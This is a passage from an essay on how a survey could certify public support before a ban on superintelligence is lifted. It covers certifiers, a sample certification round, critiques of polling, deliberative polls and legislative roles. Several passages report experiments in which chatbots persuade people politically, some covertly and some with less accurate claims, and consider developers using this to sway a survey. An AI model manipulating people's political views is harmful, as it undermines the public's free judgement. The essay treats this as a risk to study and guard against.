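Outside the United States, support for international control is wider but not very strong. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of hypothetical regulations with randomly varied features. Overall, they preferred international to national regulation by only about 3 percentage points, a quarter as large as their preference for safety over innovation. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom leaned towards international regulation,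 Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. An international certifier would therefore have the least support in the two countries whose companies are furthest ahead in AI.

### Who could make the declaration

The table compares six candidates for the final declaration.

| Candidate | Independence | Expertise in surveys | Legal authority | Accountability | Reach across borders |
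|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Low | Relies on advisers | Strong | Voters can remove the government | None |
| Legislature | Low, since members will have taken sides | Low | Strongest | Members face election | None |
| Electoral commission | Fairly high in Britain, weaker in the United States | Good on questions, less on sampling | Covers votes, so surveys need a new law | To the legislature and courts | None |
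| National statistics office | High until a figure becomes political | Highest | Needs a new law | To ministers or the legislature | Through joint work with other offices |
| Academic board | High towards government, less certain towards AI companies | High | None of its own | Weak | Members can come from many countries |
| International body | Depends on the states that pay for it | Can hire experts | Only what a treaty grants | Weak, and remote from voters | Widest |

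A minister or a legislature has the authority to certify the result but also a stake in it. Northern Ireland's border poll rules and Canada's clear-majority test both leave politicians to judge the evidence after they have seen it. A legislature is better suited to making the separate decision that should follow a successful survey, when its members can openly weigh what the survey does not measure.

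National statistics offices know the most about surveys, but certifying the result could harm their other work. If half the country thought an office had wrongly opened the way to superintelligence, people might stop trusting its unemployment figures or refuse to answer its interviewers. These offices would be better suited to auditing the survey or doing the fieldwork.

An academic board could write the question well, but it would be a weaker certifier because it has no legal authority, and boards that nominate their own successors aren't accountable to anyone in particular. Some academics also receive money from AI companies, and American Republicans have tended to trust scientists less than Democrats do.

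Electoral commissions seem the best fit where they are strong. At UK-wide referendums, the chair of the Electoral Commission normally acts as chief counting officer and announces the result, which the commission cannot change even if it dislikes it. The commission also assesses the referendum question, so somebody else would have to do that if the commission certified the result. The United States has no equivalent. The Federal Election Commission enforces campaign finance law and does not count votes, and it has repeatedly lacked enough members to make decisions. Congress would have to create a new body. Congress could probably give that body's declaration legal force, because the Supreme Court has upheld laws that take effect when an official finds that a condition has been met.

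None of the national bodies can speak for people in other countries. As a practical compromise, each country could certify its own result, and an international body could check that they all used the same protocol and announce how many passed. Foreign election observers do something similar when they assess a vote without deciding who won. Some governments would refuse to let foreigners audit a survey of their citizens, and the arrangement would not work in those countries.

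### An illustration of one round

In this invented round, scientists have agreed on safety, the law's threshold is 60 per cent, and two firms each interview 2,500 adults, one face to face and the other through a panel recruited at random. The average of the two results must reach 65.2 per cent. The extra 5.2 points allow for sampling error, repeated tests and a 3-point bias. The whole round is completed within the six months between tests.

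| Weeks | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question board | Publishes the question and the protocol, with the interview dates in a sealed record |
| 1 to 5 | Legislature and public | May object to the wording or the rules, and then lose that right |
| 8 to 13 | Two survey firms | Carry out the interviews |
| 14 to 15 | Analysts | Remove suspect responses and calculate weights without seeing answers to the main question |
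| 16 | Auditor | Repeats that work and lists every departure from the protocol |
| 17 | Analysts and auditor | Unseal the answers and calculate the result separately |
| 18 | Certifier | Publishes the result, the audit and a provisional declaration |
| 18 to 21 | Anyone affected | May appeal to a court |
| 22 to 25 | Court | Rules on appeals |
| 26 | Certifier | Makes the declaration final |

If the firms found 67 and 66 per cent, the average would be 66.5 and the certifier would declare a pass. The ban would stay in place until a second pass six months later and a vote in the legislature.

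Suppose the panel survey found 68 per cent and the face-to-face survey 63. The average is 65.5, which is just enough, but the two results are 5 points apart. With samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in 1,000, so the gap is probably due to differences in the firms' methods.

The protocol needs a rule for handling disagreement between the two surveys before anyone knows which firm will report more support. In the illustration, if the results differ by more than 4 points, both surveys go back to the auditor, who must finish within a week. Fresh staff, who know the size of the gap but not which firm had the higher figure, look for mistakes. If they find a serious one, the faulty survey is void and the round fails. If they find nothing, the lower figure counts. Here they find nothing, and because the lower figure, 63, is below 65.2, the certifier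 declares that support has not met the threshold.

Calling in a third firm and siding with the majority can still give the wrong result, because two firms can share an error. Among the three vaccination surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked, siding with the majority would have meant accepting the two least accurate.

The rule makes the test harder to pass than the published mark suggests, and legislators should know this when they set the mark. If each firm's own error, from chance and its house methods together, is typically 2 points, honest firms will differ by more than 4 points in about 16 per cent of rounds, and the rule will use the lower figure in those rounds. Someone who wanted to keep the ban could also exploit the rule by sabotaging one of the surveys, which is a reason to keep the firms' names secret until fieldwork ends.

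Results from polls outside the protocol will also differ from the official ones, sometimes only because the polls offer people different choices, as those by the AI Policy Institute (2026) and the Future of Life Institute did. The certifier should explain such differences publicly but give unregistered polls no weight, because otherwise sponsors would commission them to influence certification.

In the illustration, a group of developers appeals, arguing that the average had passed and that counting the lower figure is unreasonable. The court rejects the appeal because the rule was public and the time for objecting to it ended in week 5. The developers would have had a better case if a firm had skipped some of the repeat visits the protocol required. The court would then have used the protocol's list of tolerable departures to judge whether the omission could have changed the result.

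Appeals have to end before a certificate takes effect. In June 2026, a political party, Restore Britain, complained to Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, that the BBC had left its candidate out of a programme two weeks before polling day. According to Ofcom (2026), the party said it could not wait for the BBC's own process because by then "the election will be over and the harm will be irreversible". Ofcom ruled in eight days, but the programme had already aired. A company with a provisional certificate could likewise start training a system while a court was still considering an appeal, so the ban should remain in force until the last appeal has failed.

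## Should a survey decide at all?

Even if a certifier follows every rule in its protocol, some people will think that no survey should settle the matter. Some doubt that answering a pollster amounts to consent, or that anyone should make so grave a choice in a minute on the phone. A result with legal force would also attract attempts to manipulate it, and many people think that elected representatives or voters should decide instead. These objections matter much more if a passing result would lift a ban automatically than if a legislature could ignore it.

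### Is answering a pollster a form of consent?

To consent is to knowingly authorise something. A person who answers a survey reports an attitude and normally authorises nothing. Most people would not even be interviewed, since a survey with 5,000 interviews would reach about one American adult in 50,000. On this argument, a survey can at best show that the public would agree to superintelligence if asked, not that it has agreed.

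The sociologist Herbert Blumer doubted that polls measured public opinion. *Public Opinion and Public Opinion Polling* (Blumer, 1948) argues that opinion reaches a government through groups such as companies, unions and farmers' organisations, which press their positions on officials. Officials weigh each position by who backs it and how much trouble those backers might cause. A pollster gives an archbishop and an itinerant labourer equal weight and learns nothing about their followings. A poll therefore adds up separate individuals, while Blumer thought public opinion came from groups with unequal influence.

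Blumer accepted that polls suit activities in which people act separately and count equally, such as voting or buying toothpaste. The public-support condition is easiest to understand as something like a vote, in which an AI executive counts for no more than anyone else, so this concession largely answers his objection here. He anticipated this reply and called it a "dubious proposal for social reform", because it concerns how public opinion ought to work. But a law that made a ban depend on public support would openly be a reform. Blumer also allowed that a poll used as a kind of referendum might correct the ordinary process, though not replace it.

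The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973) that pollsters assume that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions carry the same weight, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. In the files of French polling institutes, he found fewer than 20 questions about education from 1960 to 1963 and more than 200 from the years after the protests of May 1968. The pollsters had become interested in education when politicians did, and they often asked about politics in schools but very rarely about how teachers taught.

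A careful protocol can deal with some of these objections. For example, Bourdieu criticised pollsters for leaving out people who do not reply, but a certifier can keep them in the total.

Imposing the question is harder to avoid. A person asked whether the ban should stay or end may care mainly about who would own superintelligence, or whether there would be any work left. They have to turn that concern into one of the two answers, and the certifier will not know how they did it.

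The strongest defence of surveys compares them with the other ways governments hear from the public. Verba (1996), in *The Citizen as Respondent*, pointed out that writing to politicians, giving money and organising meetings all take resources that are very unequally distributed. In his American data, about 90 per cent of highly educated professionals reported planning meetings and giving presentations, against about 5 per cent of workers in lower-status jobs who had only finished high school. Recipients of Social Security, the public pension, were three times as likely to have been politically active about their programme as recipients of a welfare benefit for poor families, although the welfare recipients were more than twice as likely to report serious problems meeting basic needs. In a good survey, researchers seek out people like these welfare recipients and give their answers full weight.

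This seems right for superintelligence, because a government that judged public support from letters, lobbying and hearings would hear mostly from AI companies and organised campaigners. But Verba defended surveys only as a source of information, so his argument does not show that a survey result can authorise superintelligence. He rejected "government by survey", partly because whoever pays for a survey chooses the questions, and he thought people with intense views deserved some extra influence.

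In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) call for a "democratic greenlight" before anyone builds artificial general intelligence. They warn that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because the organisation that invites the inputs still sets the agenda. A binding survey would be more than an input, but it would give control to a few thousand unelected people. A referendum or a vote in a legislature would not get every individual's consent either, but it would give all voters a part in the decision, directly or through representatives they can remove.

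### What people think once they have studied the question

Most people have little reason to study superintelligence before a pollster calls, because one opinion among millions will hardly affect the result. Political scientists call this rational ignorance. If making a decision this large well requires some knowledge and reflection, and people answer ordinary surveys without either, then such surveys are a poor way to make it.

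James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, devised the Deliberative Poll in 1988 to deal with this problem. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the steps. The organisers poll a random sample, then give participants balanced briefing materials that others have vetted. The participants discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, before the organisers poll them again. Many of these polls also have a control group that answers both questionnaires without deliberating, which shows how much opinion would have changed anyway. Fishkin told democracy.community that the method overcomes rational ignorance because each person has "one voice in a small group of 10" instead of one in millions.

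A user of the Effective Altruism Forum suggested holding a Deliberative Poll about artificial general intelligence (qfrerichs22d (2019), in *Deliberative Polling*). No published Deliberative Poll appears to have tested support for superintelligence, but several have covered other uses of AI.

In Norway, Sveinung Arnesen, Fishkin and colleagues ran a deliberative poll on AI in the public sector. Participants considered whether AI should help officials resettle refugees, move people from welfare into work and decide on parole. The researchers polled them before and after the deliberation, and used a control group. According to the abstract in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, participants became more supportive overall of using AI in these decisions once they knew more about the cases.

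Other deliberations have moved opinion in the same direction. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes a forum in several countries, with a control group of about 1,000. In several of the countries, participants came away with a much stronger sense of AI's benefits. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* reports on 503 people in the United States and India who discussed AI agents in November 2025. They were wary of using agents for medical or financial tasks but became open to it with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. Meta and Microsoft were among the forum's partners, though outside organisations vetted the briefing materials.

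In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, by contrast, better-informed people were less willing to accept superhuman AI. The kind of knowledge may explain the difference, since the Norwegians learned about particular public services, while Bryson Gillette's quiz was partly about AI's dangers. A briefing on superintelligence could raise or lower support depending on which kind of knowledge it provided. A Deliberative Poll therefore shifts much of the power over the result from the person who writes the question to the person who writes the briefing.

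The discussions also influence the result. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that the support people expressed in a discussion strongly predicted how their group's opinions shifted, especially when they justified it well. It is reassuring that good reasons count, but if one persuasive speaker can sway a whole group, ten people from that group provide less statistical information than ten people interviewed separately.

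Deliberative samples are also small. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a US Deliberative Poll in October 2025 that had 202 participants nationally. If support is 60 per cent, a random sample of that size has a standard error of 3.4 points, before allowing for participants influencing each other. The pass mark for a 60 per cent threshold would then be about 66 per cent, even without a margin for bias. Matching the size of a 2,500-person survey would take 250 groups of ten.

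The deepest doubt about a deliberative sample would remain however large the sample was. The exercise deliberately makes participants untypical of the public by having them spend days studying superintelligence. If 45 per cent of the public supported ending the ban and 65 per cent of a deliberative sample did, Fishkin could say that the higher figure shows what the public would think if it had the time. People outside the sample could reply that they never authorised its members to think for them. Certifying the 65 per cent would mean building superintelligence without the support of most of the public, which the condition is supposed to prevent.

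In the reverse case, where 65 per cent of the public were in favour but support fell to 45 per cent among people who had studied the question, a legislature would have good reason to wait. A Deliberative Poll could therefore be a reason not to act on shallow support, but it could not substitute for support that the public did not have.

Fishkin's answer is to extend deliberation to everyone. In 2004 he and Bruce Ackerman proposed a Deliberation Day, when the whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before an election. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* investigates whether an AI-assisted moderator could make something similar practical. But many people would object to an AI moderating a debate about whether to build superintelligence.

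Adding some deliberation to an ordinary survey would be cheaper. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) refers to national surveys that briefed respondents and had them evaluate arguments for and against each policy before giving an opinion. This could work with thousands of people, but the certifier would have to defend the briefing as well as the question.

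Citizens' assemblies usually write recommendations rather than measure support as a percentage. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports 20 proposals from 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland. An assembly of that size could not certify that public support had reached a threshold, but it could help draft the conditions of a licence, which a yes-or-no survey cannot do.

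### When the result becomes a target

In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort whatever it was meant to monitor. This is now known as Campbell's law. One of his examples was the share of crimes that police solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, which improved the figures without catching anyone else. A poll on superintelligence is fairly reliable while nothing depends on it, but a favorable result in a binding poll could be worth billions of dollars to a developer.

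Someone could corrupt a survey by using AI to run fake respondents, or by bribing or frightening real ones. Changing the result by 5 points would take only 125 people in a sample of 2,500, compared with 5 million in a referendum with 100 million voters. The survey firms would therefore have to keep respondents' names secret until the certificate was final.

Respondents might also answer strategically. In a single test with two possible answers, nobody gains by lying, because a supporter who says the ban should stay only makes it more likely to stay. If the test is repeated, somebody who would accept superintelligence on the present terms might say no this time, hoping that developers would offer stricter safeguards or a share of the profits before the next test. The survey would then understate support, although people bargain in much the same way in ordinary politics. A rule that counted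 only "strong" supporters would be easier to abuse, since anyone who wanted the ban lifted could claim to feel strongly.

The most obvious tactic is to change people's minds just before the interviews. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well chatbots could do this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Their three experiments covered 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues, with conversations that lasted about nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o, moved people by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Someone could move from 20 to 32 and still disagree, so this does not mean that 12 per cent of people changed sides.

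Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point to its effect, while telling the model to supply facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42 per cent of the original change, so a conversation that moved someone by 10 points would still have an effect of about 4. The effect would therefore last easily long enough to influence a certifier's six-week round of interviews.

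These participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot for money. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one conversation in which a chatbot argued openly.

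| Treatment | Effect in standard deviations | Change on a yes-or-no version of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |

The 1-point change could easily have been chance. Covert persuasion had so little effect mainly because the subject seldom arose. Participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, and the researchers added prompts about economics when too few people had encountered the argument, but 40 per cent still never encountered it. Superintelligence might come up more naturally in a conversation with an AI, so a developer could change opinion somewhat more.

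Open persuasion is the greater worry. If a tenth of the public had such a conversation shortly before the interviews, and each responded as Velez and colleagues' participants did, national support would rise by about 2 points, which is most of a 3-point margin for bias. But a company would struggle to get that many people to sit through a political argument, and could hardly do it in secret. Persuasion might also favour the other side. The open conversation moved supporters of basic income about twice as far as it moved opponents, so it may be easier to talk people out of a large change than into one.

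A defender of surveys can fairly point out that parties also spend heavily to influence elections, and hardly anyone concludes that votes should not count. Persuading people is legitimate if the arguments are honest, and conversations with chatbots are not necessarily worse than other ways of learning about politics. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 proposals with six AI models that were not told to persuade them. Opinions tended to move in the same direction as in earlier Deliberative Polls on the same proposals. But unlike those polls, the chatbots did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

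The comparison with elections is weaker for a decision that nobody can reverse. Requiring two passes six months apart helps, because most of the effect of a single campaign would probably fade by the second test. The law could also require AI companies to keep their chatbots neutral on the question during a certification round, and the auditor could check by running thousands of test conversations.

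### Legislatures, referendums and minorities

Even a survey that nobody manipulated would produce only a percentage. A legislature can question scientists, amend a proposal and compensate people who would lose from it, and voters can remove its members. If a decision this important needs all of that, a legislature should make it.

The main weakness of this argument is that elections give legislators little guidance on AI. In the poll Jain described, only 6 per cent of voters named AI among their top two issues. Legislators could therefore vote to lift the ban against the wishes of most constituents and have little to fear at the next election, especially if AI companies were paying for their campaign. A survey can measure opinion on the ban separately from the dozens of other issues that affect how people vote.

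A referendum also isolates the issue and lets everyone take part. But the United States has no procedure for a national one, and AI could influence the campaign. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) fears that AI will flood referendum campaigns with invented supporters and messages tailored to each voter. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that the tailoring may matter less than he expects. His proposed remedy, a compulsory period for public debate before the vote, would be sensible in any case, because governments can hold referendums at short notice. In November 2024, voters in Qatar approved an end to legislative elections only weeks after the emir announced the referendum.

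Surveys, referendums and legislatures can all let a majority wrong a minority. With exactly 60 per cent support, more than 100 million American adults would be opposed or undecided, and they would still have to live with superintelligence. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, warns against letting majorities decide everything, using the example of a town that is 80 per cent Catholic voting on whether its Muslim residents may build a mosque. He also argues that a product should be allowed to exist even if only a quarter of people like it and half hate it.

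Masley makes an exception for serious risks to other people, and thinks the public should control whether their neighbours have nuclear weapons. If superintelligence's critics are right about the danger, that exception would also cover the ban, even though the majority would be denying a minority something it wanted, as in the second example. If scientists had established that superintelligence was safe, the case for letting a majority forbid it would be weaker, and a seriously ill patient waiting for a cure could reasonably ask why other people's unease should decide the matter. A high threshold favours people who do not want superintelligence over people who do. A survey cannot settle whether that is fair, though a legislature or a constitution might.

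### Three roles for a survey

A survey could trigger the end of a ban, set a condition that a proposal must meet before a vote, or only advise the people who decide.

| Role | Effect of a pass | Effect of a failure | Objections it largely escapes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding trigger | The ban ends | The ban stays | None | All four objections |
| First gate | A legislature or the voters may end the ban | The ban stays and there is no vote | Consent and snap answers | Some reward for manipulation; representatives cannot act without a pass |
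| Advisory evidence | Legislators take note | Legislators take note | Consent, snap answers and most of the reward for manipulation | Legislators can ignore the public |

The binding trigger's one real advantage is that no politician can overrule the public. However, all its protections have to be built into the survey. A good protocol could reduce manipulation and a briefing could make the answers more thoughtful, but the decision would still rest on a few thousand people, and nobody would be there to notice what the question had left out.

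Advisory surveys are the most familiar kind and seem popular. The Program for Public Consultation found that 80 per cent of Democrats and 76 per cent of Republicans thought it very or extremely important for news outlets to report whether most Americans favoured a law when Congress was about to vote on it. But an advisory survey would not satisfy the Statement on Superintelligence, because a legislature could still lift the ban with 20 per cent public support. Governments can also misuse a result that has no legal force. Altman describes a non-binding consultation on Ukraine's accession to the European Union, which Hungary's government organised within weeks in 2025 and used to claim a popular mandate for a veto it already favoured.

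The gate suits the Statement best. The Statement's prohibition has two conditions, which implies that public support is necessary but not sufficient, and the gate treats it that way. The later vote supplies the authorisation that a survey cannot. Months of debate could follow a pass, and a Deliberative Poll during that time could show legislators whether support fell once people had studied the question. Ireland has combined methods in a similar way, with citizens' assemblies on marriage equality and abortion that led to referendums (Fortune, 2023).

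Requiring the survey to show enough support before the legislature could vote would reduce the incentive to inflate support, since a company that manipulated the survey would still have to win the vote. It would do less to stop people from deflating support, because campaigners who wanted to keep the ban would only need to hold support below the pass mark to block the vote. Wrongly keeping the ban is the safer error if superintelligence is dangerous, but this rule would let a survey firm's sample prevent elected representatives from voting.

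The veto would be weaker than it looks, because in most countries a legislature can repeal an ordinary law by passing another one. A legislative majority that wanted to lift the ban could abolish the survey first. But it would have to do so openly, after a published result had shown that the public did not agree.
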